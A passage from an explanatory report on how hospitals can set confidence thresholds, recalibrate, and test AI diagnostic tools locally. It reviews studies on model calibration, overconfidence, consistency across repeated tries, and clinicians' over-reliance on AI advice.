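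Choosing model B over model A avoids 150 errors but adds 500 referrals. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does compared with the specialist's time and the patient's wait. The table shows the total burden, measured in referrals, assuming for now that the specialist is always right.

| Policy | Errors | Referrals | Cost if an error costs 3 referrals | Cost if it costs 5 | Cost if it costs 20 |
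|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, threshold 90 | 200 | 0 | 600 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Model B, threshold 90 | 50 | 500 | 650 | 750 | 1,500 |
| Refer every case | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Model A is the best choice if an error is less than about 3.3 times as bad as a referral. Model B is best if an error is between about 3.3 and 10 times as bad, and referring every case is best if it is more than 10 times as bad.

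The same reasoning gives the threshold. Passing an answer makes sense only if the chance of an error, multiplied by its cost, is less than the cost of a referral. If an error costs *k* referrals, then:

**Threshold = 1 − 1/*k***

The formula gives a threshold of 80% if an error is as bad as 5 referrals, 90% if it is as bad as 10, and 95% if it is as bad as 20. It works only if the confidence figures are accurate. With a threshold of 95%, model A would still pass every case, and the hospital would expect 50 errors but get 200.

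Specialists also make mistakes, and if they get 10% of cases wrong, model B's 500 referrals add 50 errors and double its total to 100. Referring the answers that model B gives with 90% confidence would not reduce errors, because the specialist would be wrong as often as the model.

Real systems may have to refer far more cases to keep errors low. *MedJev* (2026) describes a model that classifies medical images by scoring every possible answer and takes its confidence from those scores. Over 36,286 test images, its ECE was 0.062 and its accuracy was 62.3%. On the 14.4% of cases where it was most confident, its accuracy was 92.7%. A hospital that accepted only those answers would still refer more than 85% of cases to a clinician, and about one in 14 of the accepted answers would be wrong. We calculate that the model was right on 57% of the referred cases, so most referrals would not correct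 an error.

A single accuracy score can also hide which errors a system makes. *ConfTriage* (2026) tested a system that judges whether lung nodules are malignant. A language model settled 76.5% of the cases, and the rest went to a specialist image model. The system's F1 score was 0.882, which combines precision, the share of nodules called malignant that are malignant, with recall, the share of malignant nodules that the system catches. A system with 80% precision and 98% recall has an F1 of 0.88, and so does one with 98% precision and 80% recall, but the first misses 2% of cancers and the second misses 20%. Since a missed cancer does far more harm than an unnecessary scan, a "benign" answer needs a higher confidence threshold than a "malignant" one. *ConfTriage* calls for an audit of the model's stated confidence and a way to send cases back to a human reader.

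### Testing on local cases

A confidence threshold that works on exam questions may fail in a hospital if the model is less accurate there but its stated confidence stays the same. There are many reasons to expect lower accuracy. Exam questions supply the facts needed for an answer, while a doctor's question may leave some out. Patients may have rarer diseases or several at once. Doctors may write in abbreviations, or in a language in which the model is less accurate.

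*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested how five models respond when the right answer is missing from a question's options. The models answered 500 four-option questions from Indian medical entrance exams. A second version of each question replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", which then counted as the right choice. Confident errors are wrong answers given with confidence above 80%, as a share of all questions. The table shows results for the three OpenAI models.

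| Model | Right, original questions | ECE | Confident errors | Right, altered questions | ECE | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 0.040 | 3.4% | 19.2% | 0.600 | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 0.119 | 18.0% | 38.2% | 0.486 | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 0.193 | 24.8% | 36.8% | 0.491 | 42.4% |

GPT-5 had the lowest ECE of the three models on the original questions and the highest on the altered ones, where its accuracy fell by 64 points but its mean confidence fell only from 81 to 69. It still made the fewest confident errors on both versions, so a hospital with a confidence threshold above 80 would still have preferred it.

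The altered questions are a harsh test because they keep all their original information, so "insufficient information" isn't obviously the right answer, and a model might reasonably choose the next-best treatment listed. "None of these" would have been a fairer option. Still, the result shows that good calibration on ordinary exam questions doesn't carry over to questions where the right answer is missing, which can happen whenever a tool offers a fixed list of diagnoses.

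Tahermazandarani and colleagues also added warnings to the original questions, such as a note that the information might be insufficient for a definite diagnosis. The models' confidence barely changed, which they interpret as a failure to recognise uncertainty. But the warnings removed no information from the questions, and GPT-5's accuracy with the strongest warning was 83.6%, slightly higher than without one. Lowering its confidence would have made its calibration worse.

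#### Photographs from patients

*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview on material closer to everyday practice, phone photographs from 318 people with skin complaints. Each model listed up to three diagnoses and rated its confidence in each from 1 to 5. Three dermatologists had already reviewed every case.

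The models gave nearly the same confidence rating to their first diagnosis every time, with means between 4.1 and 4.2 and standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5. These ratings were almost unrelated to the dermatologists' confidence on the same case, with correlations of 0.05 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.08 for Gemini and 0.18 for Claude. Dolphin and Knowles conclude that a clinic shouldn't rely on such ratings to decide which cases to refer.

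When Gemini rated a diagnosis 5 out of 5, at least one of the three dermatologists had listed it 67% of the time. For GPT-4o-mini, the figure was 47%. These figures measure agreement with dermatologists, not accuracy, and dermatologists often disagree with each other. On 78 of the harder cases, one dermatologist's first choice was on either colleague's list only 58% of the time. The scoring also counted a diagnosis as wrong if the software couldn't match it to a standard category, which happened with about a tenth of Claude's diagnoses.

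An AUROC for the first diagnoses would strengthen the case for rejecting a threshold, because a model could be more confident when it is right even if the cases that are hard for it differ from those that are hard for dermatologists. But the ratings hardly vary, so any such difference in confidence would be small.

Adding the patient's age, symptoms and other details to each photograph raised the share of cases in which Claude agreed with at least one of two dermatologists from 57% to 64%, but lowered Gemini's from 68% to 65%. A hospital therefore has to test the exact prompt and patient data its tool will use.

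#### Different subjects and new versions

A model's average can hide a subject in which its confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones. In Cacioli's atlas, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.889 on professional subjects such as medicine and law, but was no better than chance in natural science, where it made few errors. Its overall AUROC of 0.712 does not show this difference. A clinical tool will get both kinds of question, such as one about a treatment guideline and one about a drug's chemistry.

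Calibration can also change after the test. When Cacioli reran GLM-5, its confidence on individual questions correlated at only 0.71 with the earlier figures, but its accuracy hardly changed, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the difference. A provider may even replace a model without changing the name that customers use. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) had to leave out Gemini 3.5 Flash because Google had withdrawn it and was sending requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash.

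A good local test uses consecutive recent cases, so nobody can pick the easy ones. The tool runs in the background while doctors work as usual, and specialists grade its answers without seeing its confidence. The hospital records the exact model version and prompt, and repeats at least part of the test when either changes.

### Recalibrating on local answers

Once specialists have graded enough local answers, the hospital can correct the model's confidence figures. Two common methods adjust the log-odds of a confidence *p*, defined as ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The log-odds are 0 for 50%, 2.20 for 90% and 2.94 for 95%.

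**Temperature scaling: new log-odds = old log-odds / *T***

**Platt scaling: new log-odds = *a* × old log-odds + *b***

The hospital chooses the constants that make the new figures fit the graded answers best, for instance by minimising the Brier score. For model A, a *T* of 2.12 reduces the log-odds from 2.94 to 1.39 and so turns 95% into 80%, its true accuracy. The same *T* would turn 90% into 74% and 60% into 55%. (This *T* has nothing to do with the temperature setting that controls how much a model's replies vary.)

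Temperature scaling leaves 50% at 50%, so it can't correct a model that states 60% and is right 40% of the time. Platt scaling can, because *b* shifts every figure up or down. Neither method works directly on a stated confidence of 100%, whose log-odds are infinite, so the hospital has to replace it with something like 99%. Since many models use only a few values, it may be simpler to replace each common value with the model's local accuracy at that value.

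These formulas can't make a model's confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. After recalibration, model A states 80% on every answer, so a threshold of 80 passes all 1,000 cases and a threshold of 81 refers them all. The hospital now knows the true error rate, which is useful, but it still can't tell which 200 answers are wrong. If an error counts as much as 5 referrals, both policies total the equivalent of 1,000 referrals, while model B totals 750. Recalibration would help just as little with the skin models that rated almost every first diagnosis 4 out of 5.

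An organisation with its own graded answers should therefore care more about a model's accuracy and discrimination than about its published ECE. It needs those answers because calibration learned on other subjects may carry over only partly, as it did in Steyvers and colleagues' tests.

A correction that is right on average can also be wrong for every group of patients. Suppose two thirds of model A's cases are adults, on whom it is right 90% of the time, and one third are children, on whom it is right 60% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so recalibration gives 80% for everyone. That is 10 points too low for adults and 20 points too high for children. Separate corrections for adults and children would fix this, but each needs enough graded cases. With 200 cases, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 2.8 points.

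The hospital should choose the correction and the threshold on one set of cases and measure the error rate on another. If it tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the fewest errors, the error rate on those same cases will be lower than the rate in later use.

### How many cases the test needs

Suppose specialists check 300 answers that the tool would have passed and find no errors. The true error rate could still be about 1%.

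If the true error rate is *p* and errors are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *n* = 300 and *p* = 1%, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. An error rate of 1% would therefore produce a clean test about once in 20 attempts, and rates above 1% are hard to reconcile with the result. Statisticians call the shortcut for this the rule of three:

**Upper limit on the error rate, if the test finds no errors ≈ 3/*n***

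A test of 300 answers without an error can't rule out an error rate of 1%, which would mean 1,000 errors a year in a tool that passes 100,000 answers. If the test finds one error, the upper limit on the error rate rises from 1% to about 1.6%. Ruling out an error rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers without an error.

Only answers above the threshold count towards *n*. Model B passes half its cases, so 300 passed answers require 600 graded cases. A system that passes 14.4% of cases, like the most confident group in *MedJev*'s results, would need about 2,080. Severe errors are rarer still. If one error in 20 could kill a patient, a test that puts an upper limit of 1% on the overall error rate will usually contain no fatal errors, so the hospital cannot use it to check that one-in-20 share.

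#### Correlated errors

Errors are often not independent. If ten questions are about the same drug, a model with a wrong belief about the drug may get all ten wrong. The 300 answers then provide less evidence than their number suggests. A rough correction, for groups of *m* related questions whose errors have a correlation of *r*, is:

**Effective number of answers = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)**

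Kelly and colleagues' benchmark has families of four closely related questions, and for the 12 best models the correlation *r* between errors in the same family was between 0.09 and 0.20. At those values, 300 answers in such families are equivalent to about 190 to 240 independent answers, which raises the upper limit from 1% to between 1.3% and 1.6%.

Larger groups weaken the test more. If the 300 answers come from 30 patients with ten questions each and *r* is 0.2, the effective number is 107 and the limit is 2.8%. If all ten answers about a patient are always right or wrong together, the hospital has in effect tested only 30 cases, and the limit is nearly 10%. Adding new patients helps more than adding questions about the same ones, and rerunning the same questions barely helps.

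### Debates, long tasks and repeated tries

Most calibration tests cover only single-question exchanges, but doctors may argue with a tool over several messages, and some tools carry out long tasks on their own.

#### Confidence in a debate

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates on six policy topics between pairs drawn from ten models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech. After writing each speech, a model privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100.

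This design can measure overconfidence without an answer key. One side wins and the other loses, so the chances of winning that the two sides state should average 50%. The average was 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the final ones, so the models became more overconfident as they read the other side's arguments.

| Debates | After opening speech | After final speech |
|---|---|---|
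| Between different models | 72.9 | 83.3 |
| Between copies of one model | 64.1 | 75.2 |
| Between copies, told the chance was exactly 50% | 50.0 | 57.1 |

In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides ended with a confidence of at least 75. Two well-calibrated models could sometimes both expect to win a debate, because each gave its figure before seeing the other's latest speech and so had different information. Prasad and Nguyen's description of this result as mathematically impossible is therefore too strong for any single debate, but well-calibrated models couldn't both expect to win often enough for their confidence to average 83.

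The request could also have confused models, because it called the figure a "bet" and told them to think of it in dollars, and a bet needn't equal a probability. But models told that the chance was 50% gave initial figures that averaged exactly 50, which suggests that most treated the figure as a probability.

Prasad and Nguyen found no link between a model's overconfidence in debates and its size, its benchmark performance or whether it was a reasoning model. With only ten models, they could have missed a moderate link. Still, the result gives a hospital no reason to assume that a model with better benchmark scores will judge an argument better. College debaters in a 2007 study were also overconfident, with a mean confidence of 65, but their confidence varied much more than the models' did.

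These findings concern persuasion, where nobody can look up the right answer. Prasad and Nguyen suggest that a software agent might similarly persist with a faulty plan, but they didn't test agents. A hospital could run the closest clinical equivalent by having doctors challenge both right and wrong answers from the model and recording how its confidence changes.

#### Long tasks

Confidence in single answers is a poor guide to success on a task with many steps. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of success and one failure ruins the result, the whole task succeeds only about 60% of the time. At 90% per step, it succeeds about 35% of the time. A model that corrects its mistakes will do better, and one whose early mistake causes errors in every later step may do worse.

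The calculation can't replace a test of whole tasks, where models can also be overconfident, as Suvarna and colleagues found on command-line tasks. A tool that can order tests or change a prescription also needs checks during the task, because by the end an error may already have reached a patient.

#### Easy questions, many times

*Humanity's First Exam*, published in November 2026, tests whether models answer easy questions correctly every time. It has 544 questions in 136 families of four. In one question, the model must count the mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues gave every question to 18 models six times. From those runs, they estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of the four questions in a family four times.

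The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the 16-try measure. The last column of the table shows what we calculate that measure would be if every try had the same, independent chance of failing.

| Model | One try | Four tries at one question | All 16 tries in a family | 16 tries if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
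| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

The models did far better than they would have if their errors were independent, because the errors were concentrated on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of questions right on one try and 97.9% right at least once in four tries. If it missed a question once, it nearly always missed it on all four tries. Asking such a model again won't catch its mistakes, and checking whether its replies agree won't either if it repeats the same wrong answer. Kelly and colleagues recorded whether replies were wrong but not whether the wrong replies matched, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often that happens.

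These figures overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. For comparison, a single person was right 90.8% of the time on the 136 original questions used to build the families, but nobody measured how consistent people are over 16 tries.

About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. Both findings matter for anyone planning to use a general model on scans or photographs.

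The benchmark doesn't require models to state their confidence, but Kelly and colleagues looked for expressions of doubt in wrong answers. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues didn't count doubt in right answers, so Anthropic's models may hedge more often whether or not they are right. A hospital that wants to use such wording as a warning should check how often it appears in both right and wrong answers.

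### The people who read the confidence

A well-chosen threshold can still fail if doctors trust the wrong answers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested this with 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries (*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 2026). Each doctor answered 16 questions. After answering each one alone, the doctor saw an answer from CORA, a tool that searches medical texts and cites them. The doctor judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

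The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In 48 decisions, the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. Doctors kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no citation supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought one did.

The difference is large, but the numbers are small. The study also doesn't prove that the citations caused the difference, because Chanda and colleagues didn't assign supportive citations at random. A doctor who found a wrong answer convincing may therefore have judged its citations more generously. Finally, the study concerns citations, not confidence figures, though both are signs of reliability that may accompany a wrong answer.

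#### When the advice is wrong on purpose

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of an animated turtle, and chose questions on which the AI's advice was almost always wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

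In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could ask for AI advice declined 3%. Another experiment measured confidence and offered some participants a bonus scheme in which they gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

| | No AI | AI available | No AI, with payment | AI available, with payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
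| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Right answers | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Mean confidence | 29.6 | 75.9 | 37.7 | 73.5 |

When people had AI advice and no payment, their mean confidence was about 66 points above their accuracy. Payment made them ask for advice less often and get more answers right, but they still did much worse than people without AI. In a later experiment where the advice appeared automatically, people without payment answered "don't know" only 1% of the time, compared with 35% for people who saw no advice.

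The experiments used film trivia, which is very different from medicine, and advice that was nearly always wrong, which is unusual. They show how people respond to bad answers but not how often people will get them. Marcoccia and colleagues also describe experiments by Shaw and Nave in which people who consulted an AI that made mistakes became less accurate but more confident, even when they were paid for accuracy.

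*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 beginner medical students. Misleading AI explanations lowered their diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. When the explanations were misleading, the students' confidence didn't reliably separate their right answers from their wrong ones, so asking them whether they were sure would have been a poor safeguard.

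#### Showing people a number

None of these experiments varied a confidence figure. Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022) describes earlier experiments that did present advice as a confidence level. People answered either/or questions, stated their confidence, saw the AI's advice, and could then revise their answers. Advice from a "worse" AI, with confidence levels closer to how people understand confidence, could lead to better decisions. The most accurate number therefore doesn't always help people most, so a hospital should test how doctors respond to the display as well as whether the number is right.

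The greatest danger may be in the referred cases, where the model is wrong most often. Suppose model B refers 500 cases to specialists who would get 10% of them wrong on their own, or 50 cases, and half of the model's answers to these cases are wrong. Suppose also that the specialists see those answers and respond as CORA's users did overall. When they are right and the model is wrong, they would switch to the wrong answer about 35% of the time. When they are wrong and the model is right, they would accept the correction about 64% of the time. By our calculation, they would make about 80 new errors and correct 16 old ones, raising the total from 50 to about 114.

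These rates come from a different task, and specialists who see a confidence of 50 may be more sceptical. The hospital could test this before launch by randomly assigning referred cases so that some specialists see the model's answer and confidence, some see only the answer, and some see neither. Specialists may still give up right answers even if they write down their own first, as CORA's users did.

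### What a benchmark comparison can and can't establish

A well-run comparison can establish:

- **A ranking on those questions, with that prompt.** If the interval for the difference excludes zero, one model really did better on that measure. Cacioli describes his atlas in this spirit, as a description of performance on MMLU and not a certification for deployment.
- **A warning sign.** A model that states 95% on everything, or is as confident when wrong as when right, needs a strong local result before anyone relies on its confidence.
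- **A reason to test further.** Ghosh and Panday's advice to weigh calibration alongside accuracy is sound for drawing up a shortlist.

It can't establish:

- **A safe threshold.** That depends on the cost of errors and referrals, and on how often the model is right on local cases.
- **A limit on rare, severe errors.** Even thousands of exam questions may contain none of the cases that would cause them, and an average over all questions gives every error the same weight.
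- **The safety of the whole system.** The outcome also depends on the prompt, the patient data, later changes to the model, and what doctors do with a wrong answer.
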